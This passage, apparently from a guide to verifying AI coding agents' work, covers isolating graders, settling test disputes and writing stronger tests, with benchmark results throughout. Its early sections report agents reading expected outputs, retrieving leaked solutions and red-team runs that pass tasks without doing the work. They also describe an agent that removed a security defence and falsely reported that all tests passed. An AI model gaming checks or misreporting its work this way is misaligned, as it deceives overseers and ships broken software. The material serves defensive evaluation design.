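Even a builder that has finished and shut down still has some influence over the grading, because the grader has to run the code it wrote. If that code runs with the same permissions as the grader, it may be able to read the expected answers or change the result. The graders in *Multi-step SWE* therefore treat the builder's code as potentially hostile:

1. The grader copies the builder's work into a separate *container*, an isolated environment with its own files, and builds the program from source. It ignores any finished program that the builder left behind, since that might not match the source.
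2. It runs the program under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write the result.
3. It ends all of the builder's processes before working out the result.
4. It records a failure if the program doesn't build, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or if grading takes too long.

Zeng, Liu and Lin attacked their own graders and found that several of these protections were necessary. An early version of one task left the expected outputs readable, and a program that exploited this passed 62 of 133 cases. After each successful attack, they added a check and confirmed that it stopped the attack but still accepted the correct solution.

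Their graders test a program from outside, for example through its command line. In an invoicing test, the grader could send in two lines of $1.07, collect the printed total, and compare it with $2.35 in a separate process. Many ordinary tests load the program's code into the same process as the expected answer, so changing the account's permissions does not fully separate the code from the answer. It makes sense to run at least the blocking and held-out tests from outside.

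Other projects have found further leaks. *sudo L7* (2026) copies its grading criteria into the container only after the agent's turn ends. It also records the agent's changes without relying on the project's own settings, which could hide an edit, and its grader ignores instruction files the agent leaves behind. *Maco-RL* (2026) removed old versions and leftover copies of the code after its models had retrieved finished solutions from them. Held-out tests can leak in the same way, because tests that someone saved in the project and later deleted are still in its history.

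There is good evidence that these measures work together. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models in an ordinary setup, with the grading scripts next to the builder's files, and in a hardened one. Hardening cut the rate of gaming from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success stayed about the same (83.2 and 82.8 percent). Protecting the grading reduced gaming by 41.5 percent on its own, and restricting file access reduced it by 36.9 percent. Gaming was detected using rules for known kinds of cheating, so new kinds may have been missed in either setup.

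*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) argues for giving agents unrestricted access, because limiting permissions makes tasks harder in uninteresting ways. A separate grader resolves most of the conflict between this view and the case for tight restrictions. The builder can install or break anything in a disposable copy of the program, as long as it has no control over the place where the grading happens.

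Separation alone still leaves weaknesses in the checks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much more repairing them helps. They had Claude Opus 5 try to pass 102 command-line tasks without doing the work, and counted a task as exploitable if at least one of three attempts succeeded. They then moved the grading into a separate environment and ran up to 15 rounds of repair, in which one agent looked for a weakness and another fixed it.

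| State of the grader | Exploitable tasks | Tasks solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3% | 96.1% |
| Separated | 47.1% | 99.0% |
| Separated and repaired | 17.6% | 98.0% |
| Repaired without separation | 53.9% | 96.1% |

The two measures work far better together than either does alone. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than the attacker, made the repairs, so a team can strengthen its checks without using a better model than its builder.

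A repair can easily make a grader too strict, so every repair had to pass three checks. A reviewer looked for weakened or changed requirements, the grader had to accept known good solutions, and an agent in a fresh context had to solve the task again. Without these checks, honest solves fell to 73.5 percent. One repair accepted all 11 known solutions but would have rejected a valid new one, and only the fresh attempt caught this.

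These percentages come from deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary builder would cheat. But hiding the grader's code still matters after the repairs, because Claude Opus 5 found a way past the checks on 71.6 percent of tasks when it could read the repaired code. Spotify hides the details of its checking scripts to keep the agent's job simple, but doing so also improves security.

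### When the builder is right about a test

A faulty test becomes more dangerous when the builder cannot change it. Biyani and Dvijotham describe an agent that had to preserve a defence against hijacked login sessions, but its corrupted test could not pass with the defence in place. The agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed. They also report an 81 percent cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on conflicted SWE-bench tasks, so recent models still have this problem.

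The loop therefore needs a way to settle disputes. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which studies tests that agents write from specifications, has useful rules for deciding whether the test or the specification caused a failure. The agent must run the failing case before it gives a verdict. It must also copy the relevant sentence from the specification word for word, and the system discards the verdict if the quotation doesn't match. A simple text search can check the quotation, which prevents an agent from basing its verdict on a rule it misremembered.

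Suppose a frozen test requires two lines of $1.03 to total $2.28. A dispute could go like this:

1. The builder stops and submits the test's name, the tax rule as written and its calculation of the correct total, $2.27.
2. A script confirms that the quotation is genuine and runs the test again.
3. An agent in a fresh context, which has seen neither the builder's code nor its argument, works out the total from the specification.
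4. A person reads both calculations and decides.

If the test is wrong, the person approves a correction, and the loop records a new baseline before grading the builder's patch as usual. If the test is right, the builder gets the explanation and continues. A dispute must never lead directly to the patch being accepted, because the builder could then avoid a difficult test by disputing it.

Sometimes neither side is right. For example, a test may require the $1.05 invoice to total $1.16 before the accountant has decided how to round half a cent. The procedure needs a verdict for such cases too. Biyani and Dvijotham found that in 51 of the 349 corrupted SWE-bench tasks, the disputed check concerned something the description never specified.

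When a system screens tasks before the builder starts, stricter screening catches more bad tasks but also delays more good ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, stopping only the tasks in which SpecGuard detected a conflict caught 57 percent of the bad ones and held up 6 percent of the good ones. Also stopping the inconclusive tasks caught about 92 percent of the bad ones but held up roughly 24 percent of the good ones. The extra delay may be worthwhile for a change to tax calculations, but it probably isn't for the wording of a help page.

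Tests can be wrong even when no agent disputes them. *Rebuild Dossier* found that agents sometimes implemented an error in a test as a requirement. They took the test to be the specification, so they had no reason to object.

### A checklist for the invoicing program

Before the builder starts:

- Give it a disposable copy of the program without customer records or passwords to live systems.
- Make the 205 visible tests read-only, and block edits to them during the fix.
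- Store the two held-out invoices, their totals and the grading scripts elsewhere, and search the project's history for old copies.
- State that the tax rule outranks any test. Remove standing rules that contradict it, such as "round every amount as soon as you calculate it".
- Provide a command for reporting a faulty test or missing access, and make sure that using it ends the run.

When the builder finishes:

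- Copy only the program's source into a clean container, add the frozen tests and build the program there.
- Run it under an account that cannot read the held-out totals or write the results.
- Require 207 results, and treat a missing one as a failure.
- Report held-out failures by name and result, with no amounts in the names. Replace any held-out invoice whose total the builder has seen.

Before trusting the setup, and again after changing the builder's model or the grader:

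- Submit the fix that always rounds up, a patch that changes a test's expected total, and a patch that doesn't build. The grader should reject all three.
- Submit two correct fixes written in different ways. The grader should accept both.
- Plant one wrong test and check that the builder's report reaches a person.

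## Writing tests that a wrong fix fails

Locking the tests prevents changes to them but doesn't fill gaps in what they check. The fix that always rounds up passes the company's three original tests without changing any off-limits files, so the company needs tests that this fix would fail.

### Run the new test on the old code

The basic check on a new test for a bug is to run it on the unfixed program, where it must fail. A test that passes there has missed the bug or checks nothing. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) warns that test files written by agents can lack *assertions*, the lines that compare a result with the expected answer. A test without assertions passes unless the program crashes, so checking only that a test file exists overstates how much the agent has verified.

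The test also has to fail because of the bug. Google's repair agent, Passerine, can write a fix and a test in the same patch. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes a step that takes the test out of the patch, runs it on the buggy code and rejects the patch if the test passes. A model can then read the bug report and the test's log to judge whether the failure reproduces the reported bug. For the invoicing program, a script could do this by looking for "expected $2.27, got $2.26" in the log, so a crash or a timeout wouldn't count.

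Even the right kind of message shows only that the test and the old program disagree. A test that wrongly requires $2.28 fails on the old code but would also fail on the correct fix, so whoever writes the test has to work out the expected total from the specification. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents get this right by running each generated test on the old code and then on the project's own fix. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a test that failed on the old code and passed on the fix in 87.8 percent of tasks, and a small Qwen model did so in 22.2 percent.

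A test can fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix, yet still let wrong fixes through. Wu and colleagues cite the SWEPatchTest benchmark, which ran generated tests against a large pool of candidate patches. With the best setup, the tests distinguished the old code from the reference fix in 59 percent of tasks, but classified every sampled patch correctly in only 9 percent. Classifying every patch correctly is demanding when tasks average more than 100 patches each, but the difference is still large.

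The test with two lines of $1.03 has the same weakness. It catches a program that rounds each line or always rounds down, but misses one that always rounds up. A test with two lines of $1.07 catches the program that always rounds up but misses the one that always rounds down. A simple way to choose inputs is to list the likely wrong fixes and make sure each one gives a wrong total on at least one input.

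Passing a test that existed before the fix, and that the agent couldn't rewrite, doesn't prove that the bug is gone, although Anthropic says it does. A fix that special-cases an invoice with two lines of $1.03 can pass such a test and leave the bug in place for nearly every other invoice.

Writing the test before the fix may matter less than running it on the old code, which a script can do in either order. On 120 bugs at Google, Cheng and colleagues told the agent to write the test first, to write the fix first, or to choose for itself. All three versions produced plausible fixes for at least as many bugs as an agent that wrote only a fix. Letting the agent choose worked best, and it usually wrote the fix first. One of the main causes of failure was that the agent fitted its fix too closely to its own test, or its test too closely to its fix, which is a good reason to have a different agent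 write the test.

### Testing the whole program

An *end-to-end test* uses the program as a customer or employee would. For the invoicing program, it would type in two lines of $1.03, send the invoice and read the total in the email that arrives. Suppose the email feature has its own copy of the tax calculation, and the builder repairs only the main one. A *unit test*, which calls one small piece of code directly, would pass on the repaired calculation, but the end-to-end test would fail because the email would still show $2.26.

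Osmani recommends end-to-end tests to teams that can concentrate on only one kind, because they check whether the whole feature works. They are slower and less stable than unit tests, but a good one records each step, so the builder can see which step failed.

The tool described in *FM-Agent* (2026) found 522 new bugs in systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines that coding agents had built, even though the developers had already used unit tests, integration tests, comparisons between versions and reviews by several agents. The tool confirmed suspected bugs by feeding inputs to the system's entry point, and it chose those inputs by analysing the code. End-to-end tests without that analysis might not have found the bugs.

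An end-to-end test still checks only one example, so a wrong fix can pass it. For instance, the email shows the right result for two lines of $1.03 even if the program always rounds up.

### Testing a rule on many invoices

A *property test* checks a rule on many generated inputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) divides such a test into a *generator*, which produces valid inputs, and an *oracle*, which checks whether the program's output is acceptable.

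For the invoicing program, the generator would create test invoices. The oracle could multiply the tax in cents by 10 and require the result to be within 5 of the subtotal in cents. On two lines of $1.03, the old program charges 20 cents in tax. Ten times that is 200, which is 6 away from the subtotal of 206, so the test fails. The correct tax of 21 cents gives 210, which is 4 away, so the test passes. When the unrounded tax ends in exactly half a cent, rounding up or down gives a difference of 5, so the test accepts both answers until the accountant decides which way to round.

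When a property test fails, libraries such as Python's Hypothesis *shrink* the input to a smaller one that still fails. The fix that always rounds up might first fail on an invoice with lines of $73.81 and $12.92. The library could shrink this to a single line of $0.01, which should total $0.01 but comes to $0.02.

A property can be true and still too weak to catch a wrong program. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting program's output is in order, which a program that loses half the list would pass. For invoices, one tempting property is that splitting an amount over several lines must not change the total, so two lines of $1.03 must cost the same as one line of $2.06. The old program fails this test because it charges $2.26 for the two lines and $2.27 for the single line. The fix that always rounds up passes it on every invoice, because it also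 works from the subtotal.

Generated inputs find common faults quickly but usually miss rare ones. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, which is more than enough to expose a fix that is wrong on 40 percent of invoices. But if a fault affects only two-line invoices totaling more than $199, and the generator draws both prices evenly up to $100, a run of 100 invoices has about a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. The generator should therefore deliberately include the largest prices, single cents and very long invoices.

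Agents can write property tests that find real bugs in mature software. Naziri and colleagues used an agent to test ten large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136 reports, maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3, and not yet answered 68.

False alarms matter more in a loop than in a bug hunt, because a blocking test for behavior that was never promised would reject correct changes. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz and DeVoe (2025) reviewed a sample of the reports that the same agent, running on an older model, produced for 100 Python packages, and judged 56 percent of them valid. Each property should therefore cite the sentence in the specification that supports it.

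### Comparing the old and new versions

*DiffTestGen* (2026) points out that differential testing, the comparison of two versions that CodeMender also uses, is especially useful when there is no separate source of expected answers. The old invoicing program is always right on one-line invoices, so it can supply the expected totals for those. The loop could run the old and fixed versions on all 10,000 one-line invoices up to $100. A correct fix that rounds half a cent the same way as before would change none of the totals, while the fix that always rounds up would change 4,000.

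Two-line invoices are harder to check because some totals have to change. The correct fix changes 25 percent of the totals and the fix that always rounds up changes 37 percent, so the count doesn't show which fix is right. The loop has to check each difference against the tax rule. Osmani also suggests removing irrelevant differences, such as spacing, before the comparison and keeping a list of approved changes.

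Often no written rule settles whether a patch that behaves differently from the developers' fix is wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an audit called PatchDiff, which compared the behaviour of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests with that of the developers' own fixes. It found suspicious differences in 260 patches, 215 of which had been missed when all the developers' tests were run. The auditors inspected 77 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. A loop that rejected every patch with a difference would have caught the 22 wrong ones, but it would also have blocked the 4 correct ones and however many of the 51 were correct.

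*DeepDiff* (2026), which checks security patches, found that trying more inputs exposed more wrong patches but could also raise more false alarms. Some of these occurred because the developers had changed the behaviour on purpose.

### Planting faults to test the tests

*Mutation testing* measures how good a test suite is. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite *kills* a mutant if a test fails on it, and otherwise the mutant *survives*. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) defines the *mutation score* as the share of mutants that the suite kills.

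Suppose the company has a correct version of the invoicing program and makes seven mutants:

| Change to the correct program | Three visible tests | With the two held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds the tax on each line | Killed | Killed |
| Always rounds down | Killed | Killed |
| Charges 11 percent tax | Killed | Killed |
| Leaves out the last line | Killed | Killed |
| Always rounds up | Survives | Killed |
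| Ignores every line after the second | Survives | Survives |
| Adds the lines in reverse order | Not counted | Not counted |
| **Mutation score** | **4 of 6 (67%)** | **5 of 6 (83%)** |

Reversing the order of the lines doesn't change any total, so no test can kill that mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) points out that a suite can't score 100 percent unless someone removes such *equivalent mutants*. Counting this one would cap the score at 6 of 7, or 86 percent.

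The surviving mutants are more useful than the mutation score because each one points to a missing test. The suite has no invoice with more than two lines. Adding one with three lines of $1.03, which should total $3.40, kills the last surviving mutant.

Even a full score covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant. In *SWE-Mutation* (2026), using more realistic faults cut the average detection rate from 71 to 40 percent. The tests must also pass on the correct program, because a test that always fails would appear to detect every fault. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) requires each test to pass on the correct program twice before counting the faults it detects.

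A loop has no correct version of the program until the builder produces one. Before that, it can check the tests by planting faults in parts of the old program that already work, such as the code that adds up the lines, and seeing whether the tests fail. It can do the same with the new code before accepting it.

### How good agent-written tests are

In many loops, an agent writes the tests as well as the code. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) used the same model to write a patch and a test for each of 449 reported issues. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their generated tests, and 50 of those (22 percent) failed the withheld evaluation. With GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 passing patches (33 percent) failed it. The study didn't separate weak tests from weak patches, and both models are now old.

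In the paper's second experiment, Ahmed and colleagues let Claude revise the patch or the test up to 15 times when its patch had failed the generated test. This produced 22 more patches that passed, but 14 of them failed the withheld tests. Hiding the generated test from Claude and returning little more than pass or fail helped only slightly. Of the 14 patches that passed under those conditions, 8 were still wrong. The numbers are small, but they suggest that repeated attempts against a weak test mostly produce patches that pass it without fixing the bug.

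The newer experiment by Tao and colleagues shows how much test quality matters. One agent wrote a test in a separate session. Once the test had failed cleanly on the old code, the system froze it, and a second agent had up to five chances to revise its patch. A small Qwen model solved 61.2 percent of tasks without any such test, 57.3 percent with tests it had written itself, and 65.3 percent with tests by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of tests went through the same procedure, so the results are good evidence that a bad test can be worse than none.

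A stronger model can also benefit from its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 81.5 to 85.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified when it used them, though some of that gain may come from the extra attempts. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it improved only from 61.6 to 62.3 percent, while feedback from the developers' tests raised its score to 73.4 percent. Tao and colleagues suspect that the generated tests focused on one behaviour when the Pro tasks required several.

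#### Tests that lock in a bug

An agent that writes tests by reading the program can mistake a bug for intended behaviour and write another test that requires two lines of $1.03 to total $2.26.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They planted faults in 145 real changes to the scientific and data-analysis projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, with up to six attempts to make the test pass and cover the changed lines.

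Depending on the project, 8.4 to 16.9 percent of the tests locked in the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed it. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error, and the generated test required that error.

Charoosaei and colleagues followed these tests through later changes to the projects, and 83 to 91 percent still protected against their fault at the end. Most test generators discard tests that fail on the current code, so the few tests that revealed a fault would normally be lost.

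The exact rates may not apply to other loops, since the faults were artificial and Haiku is a small model. The study also gave the model the faulty code as its main guide to what the program should do. A loop can avoid much of the problem by having an agent write tests from the specification in a fresh context. If one of those tests fails on the current code, the loop should check whether the code has a bug before discarding the test.

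#### Valid tests that miss too much

Tests written from a specification can be correct and still leave large gaps. *TestSuiteBench* gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and asked for complete test suites. It scored the suites on how many mutants they caught, each mutant being a version of an application with one requirement broken. Claude Opus 5 did best, but its suites caught only 55.5 percent of the mutants, even though about 96 percent of its tests were valid. GPT-6 Astra's suites caught 50.1 percent. Both models were much better at building the software than at testing it, and the programs they wrote from the same specifications passed about 92 percent of the reference tests.

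The missing tests often involved combinations. One search tool had to accept several files at once, and a mutant ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 tested two files and caught it, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one. Letting Sol run a correct version of the program hardly helped, raising its score from 37.7 to 38.1 percent. Merging the suites of three models killed 59 percent of the mutants, compared with 54 percent for Opus alone.

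These scores probably understate how well the suites would catch cruder mistakes. The benchmark's faults are narrow by design, and 73 percent of them made only one reference test fail.

Agents' tests can also catch more bugs than people's. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by a model detected 69 percent of 29 real Python bugs, while human-written tests detected 17.2 percent. However, the model was given relevant project context retrieved for each bug, and the human tests were general-purpose. The result therefore supports asking an agent for tests when a bug comes in, but doesn't show that agents write better test suites overall.

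### When richer visible tests help

If agents' tests miss combinations of features, a team could add them to the tests the builder sees. Zhao and colleagues, whose SpecBench builders scored far higher on visible tests than on held-out ones, tried this. They kept the held-out suite the same and compared three visible suites: one that tested single features, one that added tests of features working together, and one whose combined tests were about as hard as the held-out ones.

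Adding combined tests cut the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates from 35 to 9 points on the SQL database, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. The gap hardly changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that richer tests help a builder that can do the work but has had no sign that something is missing. On the compiler, the builder struggled to meet the extra tests' conflicting requirements in tightly connected code.

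The gap is hard to interpret here because the visible suite changed too. A harder visible suite can lower the visible score, and so shrink the gap, even if the program hasn't improved. The database result is also imprecise, since a fall of 26 points corresponds to only about three of that task's held-out tests. The experiment still offers some support for adding combined tests.

Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed its developers' whole suite of more than 900 valid programs. It also passed more than 97 percent of SpecBench's tests that combined several features in valid programs. But its score fell from 97.8 percent on the visible tests to 83.3 percent on the held-out ones, almost entirely because of 61 tests that gave it invalid programs to reject. It accepted programs that declared the same variable twice, stored text in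 a numeric variable or tried to exit a loop when they weren't in one. More tests with valid programs would not have helped.

The invoicing company could make the same mistake even with a million generated invoices if all of them were valid. It also needs to test a line without a price, a price written in words and an invoice with no lines. If the specification doesn't cover one of these cases, the company needs to ask the accountant about that too.

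### Which tests to show and which to hold back

The builder needs enough visible tests to understand the job and find its own mistakes. The held-out tests should cover the same requirements with different values and combinations:

| Kind of test | Show the builder | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Reported bug | Two lines of $1.03 | Two lines of $1.07; one line of $1.04 |
| Combined features | A discounted invoice with tax | A credit note for a discounted invoice |
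| End-to-end | One invoice sent by email | A three-line invoice sent by email and exported |
| Invalid input | A line without a price | A price written in words |
| Property | The tax rule and the generator | The invoices generated for the final check |
| Old against new | The list of approved changes | The invoices used in the comparison |

Each kind of test should appear in both the tests the builder sees and the held-out tests. If the builder sees only tests of single features, it may never learn that the features don't work together. If the held-out tests contain only valid invoices, they won't check how the program handles invalid ones.

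Property tests are particularly easy to split between the builder and the final check. The builder can read the rule and run the generator freely, and the loop draws new invoices for the final check. The builder could memorise three totals, but storing the answers for 100 million two-line invoices is impractical. If the final check finds a counterexample, the loop can show it to the builder, because the next check will use different invoices.

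The results from Ahmed and colleagues are a reason to be careful with other held-out tests, even if the builder sees only whether they passed. After several rounds of this feedback, the loop begins to select patches that suit those tests. A team can keep a few tests in reserve and run them only when the loop is otherwise ready to accept the change. If a reserve test fails, the team moves it to the ordinary held-out tests and writes a replacement.

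Held-out tests need at least as much scrutiny as visible ones, because a builder can't dispute a test it has never seen. Wu and colleagues describe a project that strengthened the tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then found that new tests for 53 of the tasks depended on details of the reference patch. The project revised or removed those tests before its main evaluation. A loop that skipped this step could repeatedly reject a correct fix, and the builder would have no way to find out why.

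## Checking that earlier work still holds

The tests for the rounding fix cover what the fix was supposed to change. Before accepting the fix, the loop must also check whether the rest of the program still works, by running the pass-to-pass tests on the new code and comparing the results with the baseline.

### Comparing results test by test

The comparison has to go by test name, because each combination of old and new results calls for a different response:

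| Baseline | After the change | What it means | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | The tested behaviour survived | Nothing |
| Passed | Failed, skipped or missing | Probably a regression | Reruns the test by a fixed rule, then rejects the change if the failure stands |
| Failed | Passed | The change repaired an old fault | Adds the test to the pass-to-pass tests |
| Failed | Failed | The old fault remains | Keeps it on the list without blaming this change |
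| Unstable | Either | Nothing reliable | Leaves it out of the decision until someone repairs the test |

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* describes a strict version of this comparison. Its grader restores the frozen tests, then runs them on the program the agent received and the one it submitted. Only a plain pass counts, so an agent gains nothing by deleting, renaming or skipping a test. If the agent missed a requirement earlier, the tests for it stay on the list until a later change makes them pass.

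Some old tests should fail, because developers change behaviour on purpose. The benchmark follows the real histories of 140 open-source projects. After 20 changes, the developers' own code failed about a quarter of the tests written for earlier changes. The grader could exclude those tests because it had the developers' code for comparison. A loop has no such reference, so a person has to approve each reversal beforehand, as with the tax authority's new rounding rule.

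### How often changes break old tests

In TensorBench, Yan and Kjolstad counted how many of each agent's 199 changes to a numerical library broke at least one test that had passed before:

| Model | Changes that broke an old test | Changes that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.6% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28.1% | 36.2% |
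| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.2% | 22.1% |

Newer models did not always break fewer old tests. GPT-5.4 completed slightly more tasks than GPT-5.3-Codex but broke old tests more often, and GPT-5.5 then improved on both measures. A team that upgrades its builder should measure regressions separately instead of assuming they fall as task completion rises.

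These rates are probably higher than they would be in a normal loop. The agents' task descriptions included an instruction not to run the test suite, so most of the agents didn't get the feedback that would have revealed the damage. Also, the library is a compiler in which many features share the same code, so one mistake can affect many tests. Still, the experiment gives a fair idea of what happens if a loop checks only the new work. In 19 of GPT-5.5's failed runs, every test the agent had written passed but an older test failed, so a loop that ran only the agent's tests would have accepted those runs.

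### Which tests to run

Running the whole suite is safest, and for the invoicing program it takes only minutes. When a suite takes hours, a team can use *regression test selection*, which runs only the tests that a change could affect. A tool finds those tests by tracing dependencies between parts of the program. It can trace them between whole files, which is simple but selects many tests, or between individual functions, which selects fewer but needs more detailed analysis.

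Suppose the builder edits the function that calculates tax. A test selection tool would pick the tests that call the function directly and the tests of invoice totals, which call it indirectly. It could easily miss the tests for the monthly tax report, because the report reads saved totals from a database and never calls the function. But the report will be wrong if those totals are. Selected tests are therefore good for quick feedback while the builder works, but the full suite should still run before the loop accepts the change.

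Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, adapted test selection for coding agents. Their tool reads a Python program and records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which tests use which code. It then scores each test by how closely it is linked to the changed files:

score = 0.7 × weight for the type of link + 0.3 × confidence in the link

A test that calls the changed code directly scores about 0.97, one that reaches it through other functions about 0.66, and one that only imports the changed file about 0.49. The agent gets the result as a plain text file, where it can look up the tests for the code it has edited. The researchers chose the weights by judgment and later tuned them, so another program may need different ones.

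They tested this on 100 repair tasks with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model that they had compressed to run on consumer hardware:

| Instructions to the agent | Patches produced | Old tests broken | Patches that broke at least one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86 | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 26 | 31 |
| Write tests first | 75 | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 25 | 31 |
| Write tests first, with the list of affected tests | 74 | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) | 25 | 29 |

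When the agent knew which tests to check, the share of broken tests fell by 70 percent. But the share of patches that broke something rose from 30 percent to about a third, because the agent produced fewer patches overall but nearly as many harmful ones.

Alonso and colleagues prefer the first measure because it reflects how severe the damage was. But it depends heavily on a few patches, as their own examples show. On one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the ordinary patch broke all 322 old tests, while the patch made with the list broke 12. On another, the ordinary patch broke all 80, and the agent with the list produced no patch. The list reduced the number of broken tests by 407 overall, and these two tasks account for 390 of that reduction. Without them, the rates are 1.8 percent and 1.7 percent. The apparent harm from telling the agent to write tests first also comes mostly from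 a few patches, with four causing 683 of the 799 failures.

A loop with a blocking regression tier rejects a patch whether it breaks one test or 322, so the number of damaging patches matters more than how many tests each one breaks. The list made no difference to the number of damaging patches. It is easy to provide and may help a builder avoid or repair the worst breakages, but the experiment gives no reason to skip the full suite. A stronger builder may also find the right tests without a list.

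### Rerunning unstable tests

A few unstable tests will get past even a careful baseline. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* ran every test three times before each change and three times after it. A test that fails at random one time in ten still has a 53 percent chance of passing all six runs, and the study later had to discard four chains of tasks because the results varied on identical software.

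When such a test fails on a new change, rerunning it until it passes also hides real faults. Suppose a change makes the emailed invoice arrive without its total half the time. If one pass in three runs is enough, the loop will accept that change 88 percent of the time.

The rule for reruns should be fixed before the builder starts, and it should test the old code as well as the new:

1. Run the failing test 20 more times on each version, each time in a clean copy.
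2. If the old version never fails, count the failure as a regression, even if most of the new runs pass.
3. If both versions fail about equally often, mark the test as unstable, leave it out of the decision and open a job to repair it.
4. If the new version fails much more often, for example 15 times against 1, treat the failure as a regression and have a person look at it.

This rule can still give the wrong result. A test that randomly fails one time in ten has about a 12 percent chance of passing all 20 runs on the old code, and the loop would then attribute the failure to a harmless change. More runs reduce that risk, and a builder that judges the test to be faulty can report it like any other faulty test.

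### Merging one change at a time

Suppose two builders work on the invoicing program at once. One moves the tax calculation from each line to the subtotal and deletes the old function. The other adds discounts using code that calls that function. Each change passes every test on its own, but the program crashes on discounted invoices once both are merged.

A merge queue like the Claude Code team's prevents this by handling one change at a time. The loop applies the first change in the queue to the latest accepted version and runs all the blocking checks. If the change passes, the loop merges it and records a new baseline. It then moves on to the next change. If a stable test breaks, the change just applied is the cause, so nobody has to search through a day's work to find it.

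If the queue tests one change at a time and each check takes 20 minutes, it can merge at most 72 changes a day. A busier team can test several changes as a group and split the group if a test fails, which saves time as long as most groups pass.

The order also matters because each builder starts from the code the previous one changed. If the loop checks only at the end of the day, later changes may already depend on a mistake that an earlier check would have caught.

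### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by two Amazon researchers, measured the effects of leaving mistakes uncaught. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The researchers found changes in which developers had updated the program and its tests together, and kept those whose new tests failed on the old code and passed on the new. A Claude model wrote each request from those tests without seeing the developers' code. Models from three companies then had to agree that the request described everything the tests required. Finally, the developers' own code had to pass the tests at every step.

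The agent starts each request in a fresh context, working on the program as it stood after the previous request. It never sees the benchmark's tests, and nobody tells it whether its earlier work was right. The grader checks the program after each request, but the chain of requests continues even if the program fails. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

The models succeeded about 95 percent of the time on single requests that started from the developers' code. They completed only 51 percent of the chains, in which the final program had to pass every test that still applied.

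| Model | Chains completed | Chains with no failure at any step | Attempts that broke a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
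| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

The second column is higher than the third because agents sometimes repaired an earlier failure before the chain ended. Only 14 to 33 percent of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, depending on the model, and most of those repairs came within two requests.

The models completed 66 to 84 percent of requests within the chains, compared with 95 percent of single requests. Much of that difference is because the grader counts a request as incomplete while any earlier fault remains in the program, so one early mistake can affect many later results. Claude Opus 5.5 introduced a new failure in only about 4 percent of its requests, but 16 percent counted as incomplete.

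#### How small failure rates add up

If every request has the same chance *h* of introducing a failure, the chance that *n* requests in a row are all clean is (1 − *h*)ⁿ:

| Chance of failure per request | 5 requests | 20 requests | 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 78% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 22% |
| 6% | 73% | 29% | 5% |

In BOBA-Bench, a chain that was still clean had about a 3 to 6 percent chance of failing at its next request, depending on the model. This rate was no lower late in a chain than at the start. With each model's rate, the formula predicts that model's share of clean chains to within three percentage points.

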